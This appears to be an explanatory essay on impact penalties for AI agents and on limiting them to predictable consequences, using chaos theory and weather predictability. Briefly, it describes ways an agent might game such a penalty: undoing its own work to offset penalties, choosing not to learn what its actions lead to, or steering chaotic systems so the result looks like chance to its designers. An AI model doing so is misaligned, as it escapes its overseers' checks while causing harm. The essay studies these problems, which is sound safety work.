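# Restricting impact penalties in AI agents to predictable consequences

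## What is an impact penalty, and why limit it to predictable consequences?

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's objective and that grows with the change the agent makes to the world. It is meant to discourage side effects, which are changes the agent causes that its task did not require. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example, in which a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer. The objective leaves out the vase, so an agent that optimises that objective will knock over the vase to save even a little time.

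The designers could penalise the robot for breaking the vase. But the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every such thing in advance. They thought a general solution was worth seeking, partly because side effects are similar across tasks. Knocking over furniture, for example, is bad whether the robot is cleaning or painting. Side effects also tend to be harmful, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves, so a random disturbance is more likely to spoil something than improve it. They therefore proposed penalising change itself and leaving the agent to find a way of doing its job that disturbs little.

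*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) considers systems far more capable than a household robot that might break a vase. Such a system could satisfy the literal instruction to cure a patient's cancer by killing her and destroying every cell in her body, or the instruction to filter spam by shutting down the internet. Designers can write in exceptions, but the more powerful the system, the more exceptions it needs. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that a system with little effect on the world would be safe even with a carelessly written goal, because it would make a few more paperclips or filter a few more messages and then stop.

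### The objective and the weight on the penalty

Most work on impact penalties uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical score. The *state* is everything about the environment that affects what happens next, including where the robot, the box and the vase are and whether the vase is whole. At each time step the agent takes an *action*, such as a step to the left, and the environment moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. Each action brings a numerical *reward*. The agent adds up its rewards using a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29. The *value function* gives, for each state, the total discounted reward the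 agent can expect from then on if it follows a particular policy, often the best one available. Several of the best-known impact penalties compare these values with and without the agent's action.

Armstrong and Levinstein wrote the general form of the objective as

U = u − μR

Here u is the agent's active goal, R is the penalty for impact, and the number μ sets how much impact matters relative to the goal. They wanted u to have an upper limit that the agent can get close to fairly easily. Otherwise, a large enough number of paperclips would outweigh the penalty for any amount of disruption.

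*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts breaking a vase with making an omelette. A robot can cross a room without breaking a vase, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. μ should therefore be large enough for the penalty to outweigh the small gain from a shortcut, but small enough that the penalty does not outweigh the large gain from an omelette. Suppose, for example, that the path through the vase earns 10, the path around it earns 9 and an omelette earns 100, and that breaking either the vase or the eggs adds 5 to R. The robot goes around the vase if μ is above 0.2, and it still makes the omelette if μ is below 20.

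Outside a worked example, nobody knows where that range lies. The obvious way to find it is to start with a μ so large that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein did not think this especially safe, because the designers might make a million small reductions without the agent doing anything, and the next might take μ past the useful range into the dangerous one. There may even be no useful range. If people notice that the AI has done anything, the news could affect economic policy or later AI development, and an agent that predicts this will count any helpful act as a large impact. Naiff and Goel (2023), in their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, add that the designers may misjudge which range μ is in, because the agent may predict long-term effects that they have not foreseen.

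### Change compared with what?

R compares the world with a baseline. The simplest baseline is the initial state, the world as it was when the agent started work, but the world also changes without the agent's help. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer who will eat it. The agent had to reach a certain square, which took the same number of steps whether or not it touched the dish. With the initial state as baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt under two of the three measures of change that they tried. Eating the dish is irreversible, so the penalty gave the agent a reason to stop the customer from doing it.

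A baseline of inaction from the start avoids this. The baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since it began or, in Armstrong and Levinstein's version, if nobody had ever successfully switched it on. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the meal no longer counts against the agent. But this baseline gives the agent a reason to undo its own work, a behavior usually called offsetting. In another simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns its reward by lifting the vase off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the agent is penalized at every step that the vase stays intact. The agent can therefore collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties.

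At each step, the stepwise inaction baseline compares what follows from the agent's latest action with what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on. Each action incurs its penalty once, when the agent takes it, so the agent can't reduce the penalty by undoing the action later. However, the comparison must include delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole an instant later, and by the time it shatters, it would shatter in the baseline too. An agent judged only on immediate effects would therefore never be penalized for breaking it. Including delayed effects means projecting both courses of events forward, with the agent inactive in each, and comparing the projections, so the penalty already depends on a forecast.

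Krakovna described a weakness of the stepwise baseline two years later, under the forum name Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. An agent has to drive a car down a straight road, and further along a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. When the agent accelerates, the forecast shows the car running the light and hitting the pedestrian, and the agent is penalized immediately. The collision is then the default outcome, so driving on adds no further penalty, while braking would be a deviation and would probably be penalized. The agent therefore has no incentive to stop. The baseline of inaction from the start would provide one, since in that world the car never moved. It would also bring back offsetting, though offsetting is desirable in this case.

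### Where the unpredictable comes in

Naiff and Goel divide the design of a low-impact agent into three problems: the baseline, the impact measure, and the world model. The impact measure has to settle which differences between the actual world and the baseline world count, and for how much. This is difficult because, as Amodei and colleagues remark, a spinning fan may count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how one describes the state. The world model is what the agent uses to predict the consequences of its actions. An agent doesn't have access to the true laws and full state of the universe, so it computes both the baseline and the deviation from it inside its own imperfect model.

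The argument for counting only predictable consequences starts from chaotic systems such as the weather, in which tiny differences grow until they alter large features. Naiff and Goel give the example of a person who decides to lift a finger. Through its effect on the weather, the movement may eventually delay a conception by a few seconds, so that a child with a different genetic makeup is born and the later course of the world changes greatly. The same is true of keeping the finger still. If R counts every difference an action ever makes, practically everything an agent could do has an enormous impact.

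*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains that when the environment is highly sensitive to ordinary actions such as moving about, both the inaction baseline and the stepwise inaction baseline lead to heavy penalties for all of them. The agent then does nothing unless the penalty's weight, μ, is small. If the designers make μ small enough for the agent to act, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real damage.

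In the invented example, suppose that any movement by the robot eventually alters the weather, which adds 1,000 to R. Standing still scores 0, going around the vase scores 9 − 1,000μ, and walking through it scores 10 − 1,005μ. Going around beats standing still only if μ is below 0.009, and it beats breaking the vase only if μ is above 0.2. No value of μ meets both conditions, so the robot never has a reason to cross the room and spare the vase. Before the weather was counted, a wide range of values gave it one. The problem is worse if R has a maximum and the change in weather alone is enough to reach it. Breaking the vase then adds nothing to R, and the penalty is saturated, meaning that it is about equally large for every action except doing nothing and can't help the robot choose between those actions.

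Describing the world more coarsely, with regional temperatures in place of the positions of air molecules, removes some of the noise, but the dynamics stay just as sensitive, as Lindner and colleagues observe. The effects of that sensitivity can also appear in the coarse description, since next month's weather is itself fairly coarse. They also reject making the agent worse at prediction, because an agent that cannot foresee the effects of its actions cannot avoid the bad ones.

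Naiff and Goel propose instead that the agent should use its world model to consider only the *predictable* impact of its actions. They argue that people who talk informally about avoiding side effects usually mean effects that someone could to some extent predict. This is the weaker part of their argument, because thalidomide's damage to unborn children was clearly a side effect, even though the doctors who prescribed the drug did not predict it. The stronger part is practical. An agent cannot choose actions to avoid consequences that look the same to it whatever it does, and penalizing those consequences only obscures the penalty for the ones it could have avoided.

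Lindner and colleagues argue instead that the core issue is that some side effects are worse than others. It does not usually matter if a robot changes the weather by moving around, but it would matter if the robot caused a hurricane, so the measure of impact should separate harmless changes from serious ones. This requires judging which outcomes are bad. Impact penalties were attractive largely because they avoided the need for a complete list of such judgements, and a test of predictability avoids it too.

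A penalty restricted to predictable consequences still needs an impact measure. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument of Armstrong's in which an AI works out that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly off balance, and that within a billion years this will shift the orbits of the planets by amounts it can estimate. If impact is measured by mass displaced, killing every human being is trivial in comparison. The restriction doesn't exclude the shift in the orbits, because the AI can predict it. To rank the killing as the larger impact, the measure must give more weight to what people care about.

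### How the idea developed

The restriction is older than the phrase "predictable impact". In a forum post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong (2012) proposed comparing the future in which an AI goes to work with the future in which a chance event erases its code beforehand. He warned that the AI should estimate the probability of a given kind of future in each case before subtracting one estimate from the other. Suppose the AI knows that its activity will move a hurricane, but has no idea from where or to where. Its two estimates of the chance that a hurricane hits any particular coast will be nearly the same, so the hurricane adds little to the measured impact. If the AI instead estimates the difference between the two futures directly, the hurricane still counts, because the AI can be sure that the futures differ without knowing how.

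A year later, Armstrong's *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013) made the limit on the AI's foresight an explicit assumption. In its thought experiment, an AI builds a paperclip inside a box surrounded by chaotically moving gas, and after an hour a bomb destroys everything in the box. The paperclip's existence physically affects everything that happens afterwards, but nobody can use it to predict anything, provided that the AI "can't unravel chaos". If the AI predicts somewhat better than its designers assumed, the penalty R rises above zero and doing nothing becomes relatively more attractive. Armstrong welcomed this as a safety feature, but conceded that the setup fails if the AI never does anything.

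Armstrong and Levinstein, in a paper dated 2015 and posted in 2017, illustrated the point with a close election. An AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and so decides the result. They held that the breakfast should not count as high impact, since many minor events could have swung so close a vote. They wanted to know which changes "can be predicted ex ante" (before the event) from the fact that someone has turned the AI on. They added in a footnote that the AI's own limitations help to distinguish small inadvertent effects from large deliberate ones, because if it has trouble predicting an event, its estimates of that event's probability with and without the AI will tend to be close.

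Naiff and Goel introduced the name in 2023 and treated the world model as a problem on a par with the baseline and the measure. They found little earlier work on what happens to an impact penalty when the agent's world model changes or when the agent tampers with that model.

### The restriction stated exactly

The agent's world model assigns a future event one probability if the agent takes a given action and another if it does nothing, which is the baseline. The action's predictable impact is the difference between these probabilities across all the events the penalty covers, and R depends only on this difference. An event that is equally probable either way adds nothing to R, even if the action in fact causes it.

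In the election, suppose the AI estimates that Alice has a 50% chance of winning whichever breakfast it serves. Serving apricots then has no predictable impact on the result. Now suppose the AI has studied the voter and estimates Alice's chance at 90% after apricots and 10% after biscuits. Serving apricots is now a high-impact act, with the same consequences as before, only because the AI knows more.

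This dependence on knowledge removes the butterfly effects but also creates difficulties. How much the penalty covers depends on how far ahead the agent can predict, which is days for some systems and centuries for others. Designers have to find a formula for R that satisfies the definition, and existing penalties may or may not do so. An agent with a better model than its makers might deliberately steer a chaotic system towards a result that looks like chance to them. An agent might also reduce its penalty by avoiding finding out what its actions lead to. If an agent releases a chemical that its model treats as harmless, it receives no penalty for poisoning people with it.

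## How far ahead can the effects of an action be predicted?

Astronomers can predict the date and path of an eclipse centuries ahead, but nobody can predict whether clouds will hide an eclipse a month away. Although physicists understand the laws of motion well in both cases, small errors grow much faster in predictions of the weather than in predictions of orbits. The rate at which errors grow also determines how far ahead an agent can predict the effects of its actions.

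### Sensitive dependence and the prediction horizon

Take two copies of a chaotic system whose starting states differ by a small amount δ. While the gap between them remains small, it grows on average by the same factor in every unit of time. After a time t it is about

δe^(λt)

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent. The larger it is, the faster the copies diverge. The gap between them grows about 2.7-fold in a time of 1/λ, called the Lyapunov time.

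A forecast behaves like one of the copies, and the real system like the other. δ is then the error in measuring the present state, and the forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerated size Δ. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm, improving the measurements brings little. Each extra day of forecast requires dividing the measurement error by the same factor again.

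The logistic map is one of the simplest chaotic systems. It repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1−x). Starting from 0.3, it goes to 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.9943. Starting from 0.3001, it follows nearly the same path at first. The gap between the two paths sometimes shrinks, since the map is almost flat near x = 0.5, but more often it widens. After twelve steps, the path from 0.3 is at 0.55 and the path from 0.3001 is at 0.15.

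The average rate of growth follows from trigonometry. Writing x as sin²θ turns 4x(1−x) into 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ). Each step therefore doubles the angle θ, along with any error in it. Errors in x also double on average, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.693 per step. If x is measured to within 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives a horizon of 23.03/0.693, or about 33 steps, before the error is as large as x itself. A measurement a thousand times better adds only ten more steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

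An action changes the present state, so its effect grows in the same way as an error. Suppose an agent knows to within 10⁻¹⁰ that x is 0.3, and pushes it to 0.3001. The values of x with and without the push are far apart by step 12, and the agent can predict both until about step 33, so for about twenty steps the effect of the push is both large and predictable. After that, the agent knows that the push has changed x, but not whether it has made x larger or smaller.

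Now suppose the push is only 10⁻¹², a hundredth of the measurement error. Its effect reaches full size at about step 40, seven steps after the forecast becomes useless. The push never noticeably changes the probability that the agent assigns to any range of values of x. It therefore has almost no predictable impact, even though it eventually puts x on a completely different path.

An effect can grow rapidly and still be predictable. If 1,000 bacteria, counted to within 1%, double every hour, there will be about 1,024,000 of them after ten hours. The error in that figure is about 10,000, ten times the original population, but it is still 1% of the total. An agent that releases the bacteria can therefore predict a large effect quite accurately.

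### Why weather forecasts have a limit

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made the first systematic study of how errors grow in the atmosphere. *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (Lorenz, 1982) describes how estimates of the growth rate developed. In Lorenz's 1965 model, which represented the atmosphere with 28 numbers, small errors doubled in about four days. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues examined three larger models and estimated a doubling time of five days. In 1969 Joseph Smagorinsky estimated three days, using a model that included moisture.

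Lorenz's 1982 estimate needed little new computing because the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts already issued daily forecasts for one to ten days ahead. Each date therefore had several forecasts, made on different days. Two forecasts for the same date amount to two runs of the same equations from slightly different states, so the gap between them shows how fast the model amplifies a difference. Lorenz measured these gaps over 100 days in the winter of 1980–81 and fitted them to the equation dE/dt = aE − bE². In this equation, an error E grows exponentially while it is small and levels off once the two forecasts differ as much as two randomly chosen weather maps. The fit gave a doubling time of 2.4 days for small errors.

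Lorenz thought better observations would extend forecasts by much less than the models implied. If the horizon formula applied as it does to the logistic map, observations a thousand times better would extend forecasts by 24 days. But the models left out thunderstorms and smaller disturbances, in which errors double within hours or minutes. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, had argued that errors at these small scales spread to larger ones. Even if meteorologists could observe the large-scale weather perfectly, the small scales would within a day or so produce errors in it about as big as those from the imperfect observations of the time.

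*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose a model that divides the atmosphere into boxes 10 kilometers wide can forecast seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes adds smaller eddies to the model. If errors grow twice as fast in the eddies added by each halving, the first halving extends the forecast by 3.5 days and the second by 1.75 days. The total is 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), which never exceeds 14 days.

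In the logistic map, measuring the starting value more precisely always lets us predict more steps ahead. In Lorenz's 1969 account, however, weather forecasts have a time limit that only perfect knowledge of the present could extend. He estimated this limit at about an hour for individual cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. Palmer noted that nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion behave this way.

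*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar figure of two weeks to a different source, the five-day doubling time for errors that Charney and colleagues reported. It also cites newer simulations in which errors level off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Palmer explains that two weeks is only an average, because some states of the atmosphere are easier to predict from than others. To identify them, forecasters run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. The weather that week is predictable if the results stay close together, but even if they scatter, forecasters can still give the probability of rain.

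Whether the smallest scales limit forecasts in practice is less clear. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms and found that the starting errors were greatest at the largest scales. They suggested that these large-scale errors, and not just errors spreading upward from small eddies, may often cause regional forecasts to fail.

The small scales matter a great deal for an agent's side effects, however, because most of what an agent disturbs is small. A robot that crosses a room stirs the air by much less than the error in any measurement of the atmosphere, much like the push of 10⁻¹² in the logistic map. If Lorenz was right, the robot's movement will change the weather all over the world within a few weeks. Although forecasters can predict the weather about two weeks ahead, no one, including the robot, could predict at any point how the movement would change it.

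### What machine-learning weather models have shown

Machine-learning models now match or beat the best physics-based weather models on many measures. Most contain no equations of fluid motion. Developers train them on about forty years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used these models to reopen the question of the two-week limit.

Vonich and Hakim repeatedly adjusted the starting state of one of them, GraphCast, to bring its forecasts closer to the weather that actually followed. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 cases, they used more precise arithmetic and adjusted the starting state to fit 32 days of weather. Those forecasts were useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard and retained some detectable skill until day 33. Vonich and Hakim argue that the real atmosphere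 is probably predictable for at least that long at large scales, which would mean that small-scale errors only weakly affect larger ones.

The method requires knowing the later weather, so the result is not a month-long forecast. It shows that a starting state exists from which GraphCast will track the weather for a month. Some of the improvement, however, comes from adjustments that cancel out GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. They acknowledge both limitations.

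GraphCast and other machine-learning weather models also handle tiny errors differently from physics-based models. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) compared six machine-learning models with ICON, a physics-based model. Each set of runs started from states that differed by a thousandth of the normal uncertainty. In the most detailed version of ICON, the kinetic energy of the difference grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours, mainly where there was rain. In coarser versions of ICON, the prediction horizon never went beyond 12 or 13 days for any starting difference tested.

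None of the machine-learning models behaved like this. In Pangu-Weather and a larger model, Aurora, tiny errors grew no faster than large ones, so the horizon kept lengthening as the starting error shrank. GraphCast reached a limit at about 15 days, but numerical noise caused it. Two other models showed rapid early growth, which disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. They concluded that physics-based models are the more reliable guide to the limits of prediction.

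*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to the training data. The data describe the atmosphere on a coarse grid and at intervals of an hour or more, so they lack most of the small, fast motions that amplify errors. The paper tests this explanation on a simplified system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at wide intervals, forecast them about seven times more accurately than a network trained on the complete data, but only the second network reproduced the very rapid growth of tiny errors.

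They found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps forecast skillfully up to 9.3 days ahead. The version with one-hour steps did so only up to 2.0 days ahead, but tiny differences grew in it almost as they do in ICON. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the coarse models forecast well because they learn the average influence of the small scales without taking on the errors that those scales amplify.

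An agent with a world model of this kind could therefore forecast the weather well but misjudge its own effect on it. It would compute a definite difference between the weather with and without its footstep, and for days it would underestimate how large that difference had become. If it treated the model's output as certain, it would classify the effect as predictable even though nobody can predict it.

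### What stays predictable

Chaos prevents long-range forecasts of particular states, but many averages remain predictable. Nobody can say where x will be after a thousand steps of the logistic map, but from almost any starting point, x spends about 20% of its time below 0.1 and another 20% above 0.9. Climate is a similar kind of average. Lorenz (1975) defined it by the statistics of many states of the atmosphere, so predicting it is a different problem from predicting the weather on a given day. One can be confident that Chicago will be warmer in July 2050 than in January 2050 without knowing anything about either month's storms.

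Some actions change the averages, unlike pushing x from 0.3 to 0.3001. For example, replacing the 4 in the formula with 3.2 makes x settle into alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80, and anyone who knows the formula can predict this a million steps ahead. A coal-fired power station has effects of both kinds. The heat from its chimneys alters next month's weather in ways nobody can foresee, while its carbon dioxide warms the climate for centuries by an amount scientists can estimate. A penalty on predictable impact would cover the warming but not the changes to next month's weather.

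Conserved quantities also stay predictable. If the molecules of a gas in a sealed, insulated box collide like billiard balls, every collision multiplies the error in a molecule's predicted direction, so a forecast of where each molecule will be fails almost immediately. But collisions do not change the total energy, so a measurement of it that is accurate to within 1% will still be accurate to within 1% a year later. The energy, the number of molecules and the volume together determine the temperature and pressure. For anyone with imperfect measurements, these three numbers contain practically everything about the gas's present state that helps to predict its distant future.

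Suppose an instrument measures each molecule's position to ten digits. With every collision, the unmeasured digits have more influence on where the molecules go, until those digits determine everything the instrument could later detect. The information in the first ten digits still exists, because the laws of motion also work in reverse, but it now affects only fine details spread over all the molecules, which no instrument can read.

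If much of the world is like the gas, one part of it can predictably affect distant parts only through a limited set of summary quantities. People already have words for many of these, such as temperature or the number of trees in a forest. That would help a designer of impact penalties, because chaos would remove most of the detail that the penalty ought to ignore. But the set need not be small. A system with trillions of variables could in principle preserve most of them, and only observation can show how many survive.

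Some details also last because something protects them. Cells copy their DNA so accurately that a single changed letter can persist for thousands of generations, and people protect things by locking doors and keeping archives. Solid objects hold their shape, so if the robot breaks the vase, it will still be broken next year, however the air in the room has moved.

### How predictable are people and societies?

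AI agents will work mostly among people, and it is much harder to say how far ahead anyone can predict human behavior. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence at scales from single molecules to whole societies and finds that both chaotic and regular behavior are possible at nearly every level.

The most convincing evidence of chaos in the brain comes from experiments on nerve cells. When researchers flash a light at a retina fewer than nine times a second, its neurons respond to each flash in the same way. Above nine flashes a second the response repeats only every second flash, above twelve only every fourth, and above fifteen it becomes chaotic. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that processes smells is normally chaotic, but it falls into a regular rhythm when the rabbit detects a smell it has learned. Recordings of the whole brain are clearly chaotic during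 an epileptic seizure, but researchers disagree about whether recordings of ordinary brain activity show chaos or noise.

A companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), says that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. AI Impacts infers that even a very capable AI could not reliably manipulate someone by testing remarks on a simulation of that person and picking the one that worked.

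People can still be predictable despite this. Most commuters will catch their usual train tomorrow, however their individual neurons fire tonight. AI Impacts accepts that the relevant parts of a brain may not be chaotic at the time, and that even chaotic behavior can have stable statistics. But the statistics can also shift unpredictably. Some chaotic systems have several quite different long-run patterns, and a small difference at the start can determine which one they settle into, in which case even a forecast of averages fails.

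The evidence for societies is thin, and AI Impacts says it has little expertise in this area. Traffic can flow chaotically. Financial markets show some signs of chaos, but these are hard to distinguish from noise, and traders who discover a pattern tend to remove it by trading on it. AI Impacts defers to historians on whether one person can have a lasting effect on history. So societies have no agreed prediction horizon comparable to the two weeks for weather. It still seems reasonable to expect averages to be more predictable than particulars here too. For example, an agent that closes a town's only factory can foresee that unemployment will rise, but not which couples will never meet as a result.

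### Control in place of prediction

The horizons so far apply to an agent that acts once and then only watches. An agent that keeps acting can predict much further ahead. In the logistic map, x = 0.75 leads back to 0.75, but any error there doubles at every step. Suppose an agent can measure x to within a millionth. If it sets x to 0.75 and leaves it alone, x will be far from 0.75 after about 20 steps. If it instead measures x after every step and nudges it back, x stays within a few millionths of 0.75, and no nudge has to be larger than that. The agent can then predict x thousands of steps ahead, as long as it keeps making these corrections.

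AI Impacts gives two conditions for controlling a chaotic system in this way. The controller must be able to affect the same variables whose small uncertainties the chaos amplifies, and it must correct the system faster than the Lyapunov time, before the divergence gets too large. For the weather, this would mean adjusting the interventions every day. For a brain, it would mean several precise corrections a second, some possibly at the scale of atoms, and AI Impacts concludes that complete control of a brain is impossible. But an agent, like an advertiser, seldom needs complete control of people to influence what they do.

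Pinball players can control a ball even though they can't predict its path far ahead. If a ball bounces between round posts that are 2 centimeters in radius and 5 centimeters apart, each bounce multiplies an error in its predicted path at least fivefold, so an error the width of an atom grows to more than 2 centimeters in twelve bounces. AI Impacts gives pinball as an example of a task in which no intelligence could plan more than a few bounces ahead. Yet skilled players can keep a ball in play for a very long time. They catch it on a flipper and send it up ramps where its path is easy to predict, so they rarely need to know where it would go after twelve bounces.

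An agent can also choose a goal that doesn't depend on the chaotic part of the system. A builder can make a roof that keeps out the rain for fifty years without being able to forecast when it will rain. So chaos limits what an agent can bring about much less than it limits what the agent can foresee.

An agent may be nearly certain of the result of measuring and pushing a chaotic system for a month, even if it has no idea what a single push will do in that time. The whole plan then has a large predictable impact, although each push on its own has very little beyond the first few steps. The stepwise inaction baseline assumes that the agent does nothing after the action it is evaluating. A penalty that uses this baseline would therefore assess each push separately, and could miss most of the impact of a long effort to steer a chaotic system such as a storm.

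## How can a penalty ignore unpredictable effects?

Even with a good world model, a sensible baseline and a list of things worth watching, an agent needs a formula that turns two predicted futures into a single number, R. Whether butterfly effects add to R depends on whether the agent compares the futures before or after averaging over its uncertainty.

Comparing first gives the *outcome distance*. The agent takes one way the world might go if it acts, and the way the same world would have gone under the baseline, and measures the gap between them. It then averages the gap over everything it is unsure of:

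R = E[d(future given action, future given baseline)]

Here d is a distance between two definite futures, such as the difference between two temperatures, and E stands for the average.

Averaging first gives the *distribution distance*. The agent works out how probable each future is if it acts and how probable each is under the baseline, and then compares the two sets of probabilities:

R = D(P(future | action), P(future | baseline))

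A common choice for D is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sets give to any event. It is 0 if the sets agree and 1 if no future is possible in both. A penalty on predictable impact may depend only on differences in probability, so it has to be some kind of distribution distance. Armstrong's advice about the hurricane, in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, amounts to choosing this order.

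### Both distances on the logistic map

The logistic map, which repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1−x), shows how the two formulas differ. Suppose again that an agent knows x is 0.3 to within 10⁻¹⁰. It can do nothing, push x by 10⁻¹², push it to 0.3001, or permanently change the 4 in the map to 3.2. The distance d is the gap between the two values of x.

If x is sin²α with the push and sin²β without it, the gap between the two values is |sin(α+β) sin(α−β)|. Every step doubles both angles and the agent's uncertainty about them, until the agent can't predict either their sum or their difference. The sine of a random angle has an average size of 2/π, so the long-run outcome distance is the average gap of (2/π)², or about 0.405. The push to 0.3001 settles at this value after about 50 steps, and the push of 10⁻¹² after about 80. Almost any other disturbance, however small, eventually reaches the same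 value.

| Action | Outcome distance at step 100 | Total variation distance at step 12 | Total variation distance at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push x by 10⁻¹² | 0.405 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Push x to 0.3001 | 0.405 | 1 | 0 |
| Change the 4 to 3.2 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |

The outcome distance is the same for both pushes, even though one is 100 million times larger than the other. It is slightly smaller for the change to 3.2, the only action whose effect the agent can still foresee at step 100. With 3.2 in the formula, x alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80, and these values are on average closer to a random value of x than a second random value would be. So an agent with this penalty would prefer changing the formula to making even the smaller push.

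The total variation distance ranks the actions more sensibly. Before the push of 10⁻¹², x could lie anywhere in a range 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ wide. The push shifts that range by 0.5% of its width, so the distance starts at 0.005. It can't grow later, because running the map never makes two sets of probabilities easier to tell apart. The push to 0.3001 moves x completely out of the old range. Its distance stays at 1 until the prediction horizon, at about step 33, and falls below 0.01 by step 40.

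But if the agent compared the futures only at step 100, the push to 0.3001 would incur no penalty, even though the agent could foresee a large effect for about twenty steps. The penalty therefore has to add up comparisons of the futures at many different times.

Total variation also ignores how far x has moved, which another distance between distributions, the earth mover's distance, takes into account. If each set of probabilities is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work, in weight times distance carried, needed to turn one pile into the other. It is also the smallest average gap that any pairing of the futures in one set with those in the other can give. The outcome distance uses one such pairing, matching each future with the one that would have happened instead, so it can never be smaller than the earth mover's distance. In a chaotic system that pairing soon becomes almost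 random, and the outcome distance is large even when the two piles have the same shape.

### Cooling a data center

A penalty of 0.405 for every disturbance is saturated, meaning that it can't rise any further. Researchers call the resulting problem *chaotic permissiveness*. If the agent is going to rearrange the whole atmosphere anyway, the penalty doesn't discourage it from doing so in a way that suits its task.

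In one test case for impact penalties, an AI has to cool a data center. It can do nothing, cool the building normally, or start an ice age, which would cool the building more efficiently. Both ways of cooling eventually change the position of practically every air molecule on Earth. Suppose that doing nothing earns 0, normal cooling earns 9 and the ice age earns 10, and that R is an outcome distance over molecules with a maximum of 1. Normal cooling then scores 9 − μ and the ice age scores 10 − μ. The AI starts the ice age if μ is below 10 and does nothing if μ is above 10, so it never cools the building normally.

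A distance between probability distributions separates normal cooling from an ice age. Normal cooling hardly changes the probability of any particular weather next year, but an ice age makes cold weather much more probable everywhere. The AI can foresee this because chaos need not prevent climate predictions (RealClimate, 2005). If R is 0.01 for normal cooling and 1 for the ice age, the AI cools the building normally for any μ between about 1 and 900.

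Measuring temperatures instead of molecules only partly fixes the outcome distance. Suppose the temperature in a town on a given date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. Two unrelated years then differ on that date by 5.6 degrees on average, so normal cooling has an outcome distance of 5.6. An ice age that lowers every temperature by 10 degrees has a clearly larger distance of 10.5. But a permanent cooling of 1 degree, which would be a serious change to the climate, has a distance of 5.7, so the penalty barely distinguishes it from running an air conditioner. The earth mover's distances are about 0 for normal cooling, 1 for the permanent 1-degree cooling and 10 for the ice age.

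Penalizing outcome distance can even encourage a large intervention, because the AI can reduce the penalty only by continually correcting the weather. A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* predicted that an AI with a coarse-grained impact penalty would release vast numbers of tiny machines to cancel its butterfly effects and force the world back towards the path it would have followed without the AI. This prediction doesn't apply to Armstrong's proposal, which compares probabilities and so doesn't penalize butterfly effects. Under his proposal, forcing the weather onto one chosen path would increase the penalty, since many paths are possible under the baseline.

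### How an event can depend on an action without becoming more probable

It may seem contradictory that an action can change whether a storm happens without changing the storm's probability. The philosopher Brett Park (2023), in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, explains how both can be true. Chaotic systems have a property called mixing. If a drop of ink falls into a glass of water and someone stirs, the ink spreads evenly through the glass wherever it fell. In a mixing system, any group of similar starting states likewise spreads over all the states the system can reach. For an event A now and an event B at a later time t, this implies

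P(B at time t | A now) → P(B) as t grows

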